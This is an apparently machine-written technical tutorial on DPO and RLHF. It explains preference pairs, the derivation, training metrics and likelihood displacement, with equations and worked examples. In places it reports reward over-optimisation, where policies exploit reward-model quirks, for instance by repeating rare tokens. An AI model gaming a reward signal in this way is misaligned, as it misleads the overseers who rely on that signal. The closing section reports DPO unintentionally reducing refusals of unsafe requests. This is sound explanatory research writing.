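# Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its variants: training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers

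## Preference pairs, reward models and the objective DPO starts from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the original ChatGPT. DPO has the same mathematical objective as RLHF but takes fewer steps, so this section explains the objective and RLHF first.

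### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Multiplying hundreds of numbers below one soon gives a result too small for a computer to handle, so in practice everyone takes logarithms and adds. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the sum, which in the notation of the DPO literature reads:

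$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A four-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 has a probability of 0.216 and a log-probability of about −1.53. Each additional token adds its own log-probability, which is zero or negative, so a long answer usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one, however good it is.

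Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), normally the stage before DPO or RLHF, raises this sum for answers worth imitating. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so when asked to summarise an article, it may well carry on writing the article. Developers therefore train it on prompts paired with good answers. They compute the loss only on the answer tokens so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than produce them.

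Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the SFT loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. Someone has to write these examples, and choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one.

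### Preference pairs

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" One answer reads "Blot it, don't rub, then soak the stain in cold water with a little detergent." Another reads "Red wine contains pigments that bind to cotton fibres." Both are true, but a labeller picks the first because it explains how to remove the stain. The prompt and the two labelled answers form a preference pair, which papers write as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing one.

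The label is only relative. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair can be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. Labels are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Careless contractors don't explain this, since Stiennon and colleagues also agreed with each other only 73% of the time when they compared summaries themselves.

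Four datasets turn up again and again in work on DPO:

- Anthropic HH (for "helpful and harmless") consists of conversations in which a labeller talked to a model and chose between two candidate replies. The labellers recorded how strongly they preferred one reply on an eight-point scale, but training used only which reply won.
- Reddit TL;DR pairs forum posts with short summaries. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it down to 123,169 posts and released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries.
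- UltraFeedback holds several answers to each prompt, with ratings from a language model in place of a human. The usual recipe, as Lambert describes it, takes the highest-rated answer as preferred and a random lower-rated one as rejected.
- Dolci-Instruct-DPO comes from the Olmo 3 family of open models and follows an approach called delta learning.

Delta learning doesn't require a judge to compare the answers. Its premise, in the words of *Olmo 3* (2025), is that the value of a pair depends primarily on "the quality of the *delta* between chosen and rejected responses", so the dataset's builders deliberately pair decent answers with clearly worse ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a simple version in which the preferred answers come from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3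 model with 0.6 billion. Model size, rather than an assessment of the answers, determines which one is labelled as preferred.

### From pairs to a reward

A pair gives an ordering, but an optimiser needs a number to increase. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one answer being preferred to another depends on the difference between their scores:

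$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap is the log of the odds that the higher-scoring answer wins.

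(The 73% here has nothing to do with the labellers' 73% agreement. Two labellers who each prefer the better answer with probability $p$, independently, agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If all pairs were equally hard, agreement of 73% would mean a $p$ of about 0.84 and a reward gap of about 1.6.)

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change its predictions. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

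The model gives each answer a single score, so it assumes that someone who on balance prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert warns that measured preferences can violate this assumption, and that pooling the choices of many labellers can hide real differences between them. A single reward may then represent an average that doesn't match any one person's preferences.

In RLHF, developers fit the reward with a second neural network, the reward model. They usually start from the SFT model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number for the whole text. Then they minimise this loss over the preference pairs:

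$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the reward model gives both answers the same score, 0.31 if it scores the preferred answer higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer higher by 1. Minimising the average loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the rewards that make the labellers' choices most probable.

Reward models can overfit when the same answers appear in many pairs. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yielded every possible pair, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data when the researchers shuffled all these pairs together, and that keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved the problem. Once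 trained, the reward model can score any single answer without comparing it to another, including answers that no labeller has seen.

### The objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy to produce answers with the highest possible reward. RLHF does this with a brake attached:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

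The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The other term uses the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is normally a copy of the policy at the start of this stage. To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the policy and averages the log-ratio, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical distributions, and it grows quickly when the policy gives high probability to answers that are very unlikely under the reference model.

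The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. For example, an answer might have a reward of 2 and be about 148 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, which is a log-ratio of 5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 times 5, or 0.5, which leaves 1.5 of the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty is 2.5, which is more than the reward.

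The KL penalty is needed mainly because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one purpose of the penalty. The other is to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. If the penalty is too weak, RLHF leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers first improve and then get worse. Lambert mentions policies that drifted into long, confident answers that were no more helpful, and others that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped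 carrying over to the other.

A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a policy has improved, so researchers look for an outside judge. The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's answer to a baseline's. The judge used to be a person but is now usually a strong language model, as in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks that recur in the DPO literature. AlpacaEval uses a fixed set of everyday instructions, and Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts.

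Win rates depend on who is judging. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, to train separate 2.8-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model beat the SFT model 70.4% of the time, and the ReMax model beat it 71.2% of the time. With a reward model as the judge, PPO did better, at 65.8% to ReMax's 62.7%. Length can also confound win rates. The human judges of Stiennon and colleagues preferred summaries from the largest RLHF model to those written by Reddit users, but the RLHF summaries were also longer. Correcting for length cut the preference by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

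### What PPO has to run

The objective is awkward to optimise because the reward is computed only after the policy has sampled a complete answer, token by token, and gradients cannot pass through that discrete sampling step. The standard solution has been a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One round of PPO goes roughly as follows.

1. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts.
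2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The reference model computes log-probabilities for the same tokens, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward.
4. A value model estimates, at each token, how much reward to expect from that point on. Comparing the estimate with what actually followed shows which tokens turned out better or worse than expected.
5. The optimiser makes the better tokens more probable and the worse ones less so. PPO clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from where it stood when the policy generated the answer.
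6. The value model gets its own update, and the loop starts again with fresh answers.

That makes four networks, the same four that Xiao and Zhu list: policy, reference model, reward model and value model. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues they were all the same size, so training a policy of 6.7 billion parameters meant running models with nearly 27 billion parameters in total. Sharing weights between the policy and the value model would have saved memory, but the researchers found that updates to the value model could then damage the policy early in training.

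Sampling also slows training, because a model can process an existing answer in one pass but has to generate a new one a token at a time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several later algorithms, including ReMax, that use somewhat fewer resources because they do without the value model. They still have to sample answers during training and need something to score them.

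RLHF did produce better summaries than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. So the objective seemed worth keeping, and the problem was the procedure used to optimise it.

All the information about human preferences in this pipeline comes from the preference pairs. The reward model summarises them, and PPO, which is laborious, adds no new judgements. Rafailov and colleagues therefore asked whether they could optimise the same objective directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

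## The DPO loss and what one training step does

Rafailov and colleagues could drop the reward model because the penalised objective has an exact solution that can be written as a formula. For any reward function, the formula gives the policy that best trades average reward against the KL penalty. It can also be rearranged to recover, from a policy and a reference model, the reward for which that policy would be the best. A language model and its frozen reference copy therefore already define a reward, which can be fitted directly to preference pairs.

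### The best policy for a given reward

For a reward $r$ and a prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides the results by their sum, $Z(x)$, so that they add up to one. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta$ at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the answer with a reward of 2 takes more than 99.99% of the probability.

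The proof is short. For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and taking the log of the formula for $\pi^*$ lets one rewrite it:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] \;=\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

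The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the minimum lies at $\pi = \pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work.

In practice, the policy can't be computed from the formula, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ different answers of 100 tokens.

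### From the optimum to a loss

DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, which both answers in a pair share. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. With $h^*(x,y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio of the best policy, which is the first logarithm in the formula above, this leaves

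$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h^*(x,y_w) - h^*(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The three-answer example confirms this. With $\beta$ at 1, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Each log-ratio is below its reward by the same amount, $\log Z = 1.03$, so the gaps between the log-ratios equal the gaps between the rewards.

What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum and choose its weights $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would for a reward model:

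$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average is over the preference pairs. The loss is the reward-model loss with $\beta\, h_\theta(x,y)$, the implicit reward, in place of the reward. The difference inside the logistic function is the margin. The KL penalty no longer has a separate term and affects the loss only through $\beta$ and the reference probabilities.

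### One update

For each pair, the training code needs four log-probabilities: those of the preferred and the rejected answer, each under the policy and under the reference model. All four are sums over the tokens of an existing answer, so nothing has to be generated. In outline, with `logp` standing for that sum:

```
for prompts, preferred, rejected in batches:
    with no_gradient():
        ref_w = logp(reference, prompts, preferred)
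        ref_l = logp(reference, prompts, rejected)
    pol_w = logp(policy, prompts, preferred)
    pol_l = logp(policy, prompts, rejected)

    margin = beta * ((pol_w - ref_w) - (pol_l - ref_l))
    loss   = mean(-log_sigmoid(margin))

    loss.backward()        # gradients reach the policy only
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The reference model never changes, so its two numbers stay the same for the whole run, and one can compute them in advance.

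Write $m$ for the margin. The gradient for one pair is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket is the direction in which the preferred answer gains log-probability relative to the rejected one. If both answers open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, so the update acts directly only on tokens from the first difference onward.

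The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the gradient and equals the probability that the rejected answer wins under the current implicit rewards. It is close to 1 for a pair that the policy gets badly wrong and close to 0 for a pair with a large positive margin.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, the loss is $\log 2$ (0.693), and the weight is 0.5. Later in training, the policy gives the two answers log-probabilities of −38 and −43. The log-ratios are now +2 and −8, so the preferred answer is about 7 times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected one about 3,000 times less probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.8, the margin is 1, the loss is 0.313, and the weight is 0.27, about half its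 starting value.

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −8 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −3 | −13 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −8 | +2 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| +10 | −40 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The two rows with a margin of 1 have the same loss and the same weight, even though the preferred answer has become 20 times less probable in one of them.

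Rafailov and colleagues say that the weight keeps the model from degenerating. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood training, which also raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, but without the weight. On the Reddit summarisation task, its output included the word "when" repeated dozens of times in a row. The formula shows why. A log-probability has no lower limit, so with a constant weight, training keeps making the rejected answer less likely long after the gap is wide enough. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap widens, though it never reaches zero. The reference probabilities are constants that enter the gradient only through the weight, so without it the reference model has no effect on the updates.

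### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

Rafailov and colleagues show that a log-ratio can stand in for any reward one might want to learn. They put two reward functions in the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt. Rewards in the same class predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which of them training finds. They prove that every class contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. A language model's output layer always meets the second condition.

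So the log-ratio that replaces the reward model can still express every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. But DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs cover the answers that matter. The loss constrains only answers that appear in some pair, and the probabilities of all others change as a side effect. PPO, by contrast, applies the penalty to whatever the policy has started to produce. For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues prefer pairs sampled from the SFT model that serves as the reference. When the pairs came from an unknown model, as with Anthropic HH, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference.

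The remaining assumption is that the policy can represent the optimum. The proof lets $\pi$ be any probability distribution over answers, but a real network can produce only the distributions its weights allow. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed that when the optimum lies outside that set, DPO finds the reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted preferences come closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of answers by how often it occurs in the data.

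Their example shows how this can lower the average reward. There are three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with a third of the probability on each. Nearly all the pairs compare A with C, and A usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$ to widen the gap between their probabilities. Raising $\theta$ also lowers the probability of B, the best answer. With $\beta$ at 1, fitting the reward gap between A and C takes a $\theta$ of about 1. The probabilities become roughly 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85.

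More data would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited pairs, labels drawn from the true rewards, and perfect optimisation. Changing the mix of pairs would help. If most of them compared A with B, DPO would lower $\theta$ and B would gain. RLHF with an accurate reward model never ends below the average reward it started from, because the starting policy is always one of its options. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, noting that this kind of estimator tends towards the policy that best fits the preferences, which need not be the available policy closest to the optimum.

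It is less clear how much this matters for a model with billions of parameters. A one-parameter policy is an extreme simplification, and the general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues holds for a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. They do offer some evidence from real models. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer to account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that misspecification limited DPO, since extra adjustable numbers in the loss could help for other reasons.

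RLHF can also be misspecified, because its reward model can be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO assuming unlimited data. If the policy and reward model are both flexible enough, the methods perform equally well. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, and sampling fresh pairs during DPO training does not reliably close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

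They also explain why the policy is more likely than the reward model to fall short. A reward model has to score a finished answer, but a policy generates one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect how much reward the rest of the answer is likely to bring, given how the reference model would continue. That function is more complicated and can take more data to learn. In one constructed task, the reward depends on only a few of many features. A reward model can exploit this and learn from fewer pairs, but the policy's target also depends on the reference model's behaviour, so it no longer involves only those few features.

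In experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), Shi and colleagues froze half the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward. RLHF beat a version of DPO that used fresh pairs. When they instead froze most of the reward model and none of the policy, DPO did better. Both results match the predictions, but freezing half of a small model is a crude way to make a policy too limited, and the results are little guide to how large the effect would be in a current model.

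A different objection concerns the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the RLHF optimum gives each preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which it often doesn't. From the formula for $\pi^*$, the optimal gap in log-probability between two answers is the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and the true reward difference is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal gap is −20 + 10, or −10, so the optimal policy still gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one.

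However, the "only if" seems too strong, because the derivation of the loss is algebra and does not require $\pi^*$ to rank the pair correctly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would arrive at the same gap of −10, so the two methods agree, though the result may be unwelcome. More usefully, they observe that the DPO loss measures improvement over the reference model, so it can fall steadily while the policy still prefers the rejected answer.

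### Reading the training log

That observation matters for anyone watching a run. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, defines the main logged quantities as follows:

- `loss` is the average DPO loss since the last log entry.
- `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` are the average implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected answers.
- `rewards/margins` is the average difference between them.
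- `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward.
- `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` are the average log-probabilities under the policy, without any comparison to the reference model.

The loss at the first step should be very close to 0.693, because by default the trainer uses the starting policy as the reference, so all margins are zero. A clearly different value suggests that the two models don't match. Reward accuracy is also meaningless at this step because the margins are zero.

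The same average loss can come from very different margins. A value of 0.35 could mean that every pair has a margin of about 0.87, or that half have a margin of 5 and the other half are still at 0. Margins and losses are also not comparable between runs with different values of $\beta$, since the same policy's margin is five times as large at $\beta = 0.5$ as at $\beta = 0.1$. A change in the likelihood of either answer can make the margin grow, so one has to look at the chosen and rejected values separately to see which moved. According to Hugging Face, the margin typically grows because rejected answers become less likely, rather than because preferred ones become more likely.

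Reward accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. An accuracy of 90% means that for 90% of pairs the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference model. The rejected answer can still be more probable under the policy. For example, if the earlier pair, with reference log-probabilities of −60 (preferred) and −40 (rejected), ends up with the same log-ratios as in the worked example, +2 and −8, the policy's log-probabilities are −58 and −48. The pair counts as correct, with a loss of 0.313, although the rejected answer is still more probable.

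Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how low the loss must go before such a ranking flips. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ in log-probability, the loss on that pair has to fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 5, that is 0.474, which is easy to reach, but it drops to 0.127 with $c$ at 20 and 0.007 with $c$ at 50. They also trained Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, on Anthropic HH. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had flipped fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the margin widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

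Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr 7B, a released chat model trained with DPO, gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 42% of the pairs in one validation set. Length explains part of this low ranking accuracy, because longer answers have lower log-probabilities and people often prefer the longer answer. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the figure to 54%. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It would be a poor one, because a model can write good answers and still give a particular answer from the dataset a low probability.

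The reverse can happen too. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with this kind of loss on pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Each pair had a valid cycle as the preferred answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. On unseen graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle 99.3% of the time. But when asked to produce a cycle, the model never produced a correct one, even for graphs it had trained on. Both results are possible because a margin of 1 with $\beta$ at 0.1 requires only that the ratio between two probabilities change by a factor of about 22,000. If a correct answer starts with a probability of one in a trillion trillion, it can gain that factor and still be practically impossible to sample.

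High accuracy on held-out pairs may also depend on how the answers are worded. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and ordinary reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models. The implicit models were usually less accurate than the ordinary ones on paraphrased or translated test answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. They argue that an implicit reward depends on the particular tokens in an answer, so raising it for one phrasing may not raise it for another with the same meaning, and may even lower it.

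None of the logged quantities measures the answers that the policy itself generates. Chen and colleagues also tracked win rate during their Pythia run. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but once the policy had moved further from the reference model, win rate began to fall while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have missed the peak win rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with DPO and two related losses. Dropping the separate reward model therefore did not remove the problem that the KL penalty was meant to control.

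## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Log-ratios of −5 and −15 give the same loss as the +2 and −8 in the earlier worked example, but a log-ratio of −5 means the preferred answer is about 150 times less probable than under the reference model. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers.

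The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability that the preferred and rejected answers lose in total must go to other answers. This does no harm if, for example, the advice to blot a wine stain loses probability to the same advice in different words. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and catastrophic when the probability goes to answers that are clearly worse.

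### Training on a single token

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the initial SFT stage, or having many training pairs or many tokens per answer. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one token to show whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three open models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

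| Model | Preferred, rejected | Preferred token's probability | Where probability went |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" as well as forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah" and "yes" as well as forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
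| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never" as well as forms of "sure" |

The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because Llama-3-8B had only shifted from "Yes" to versions with a lowercase letter or a leading space, which count as different tokens. The shift was harmful when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

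The effect can be temporary, which a table of lowest points does not show. In a further experiment without the SFT stage, "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens after five steps in seven of ten Gemma-2B runs trained to prefer "No" to "Never". By step 100, the probability of "No" had risen by 0.95 on average.

"Yes" can gain probability because of how the model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and stores another vector, the unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the tokens have similar meanings, much of what their unembeddings share cancels out, and the remaining direction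 may have little to do with the preferred token.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, and the unembeddings are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which reduces the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

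The same step also changes the unembeddings. This change always favours the preferred token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Measurements on the real models fit this explanation. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a length of 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for all six combinations in the table. However, the imbalance does not predict how far the preferred token's probability falls, since this Gemma-2B case was the most lopsided but had the smallest fall.

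### Similarity between whole answers

With longer answers, the hidden embeddings themselves also matter. Lowering the probability of one answer lowers that of another if the model represents the two in similar ways. Razin and colleagues summarise this in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

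$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

The first term estimates how much training against the rejected answer lowers the preferred answer's probability. The second term, which is subtracted, estimates how much training towards the preferred answer raises it. A higher score predicts more displacement. In the full theory, each inner product between two token positions has its own coefficient, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive and set them all to one. Computing the score then takes a single pass over the dataset, without any training.

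To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained each of the three models on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the inner product of the two answers' final hidden embeddings.

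However, this test partly measures length. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected answer has a higher score simply because its sum has more terms. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues therefore used averages instead of sums in their next experiment.

### When training on refusals reduced refusals

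That experiment used DPO to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked them as refusals or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

DPO had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers in the pair were refusals. Training made the rejected refusal less likely, but it also made the preferred one less likely, as happened with "Never" and "No", and compliant answers became more likely.

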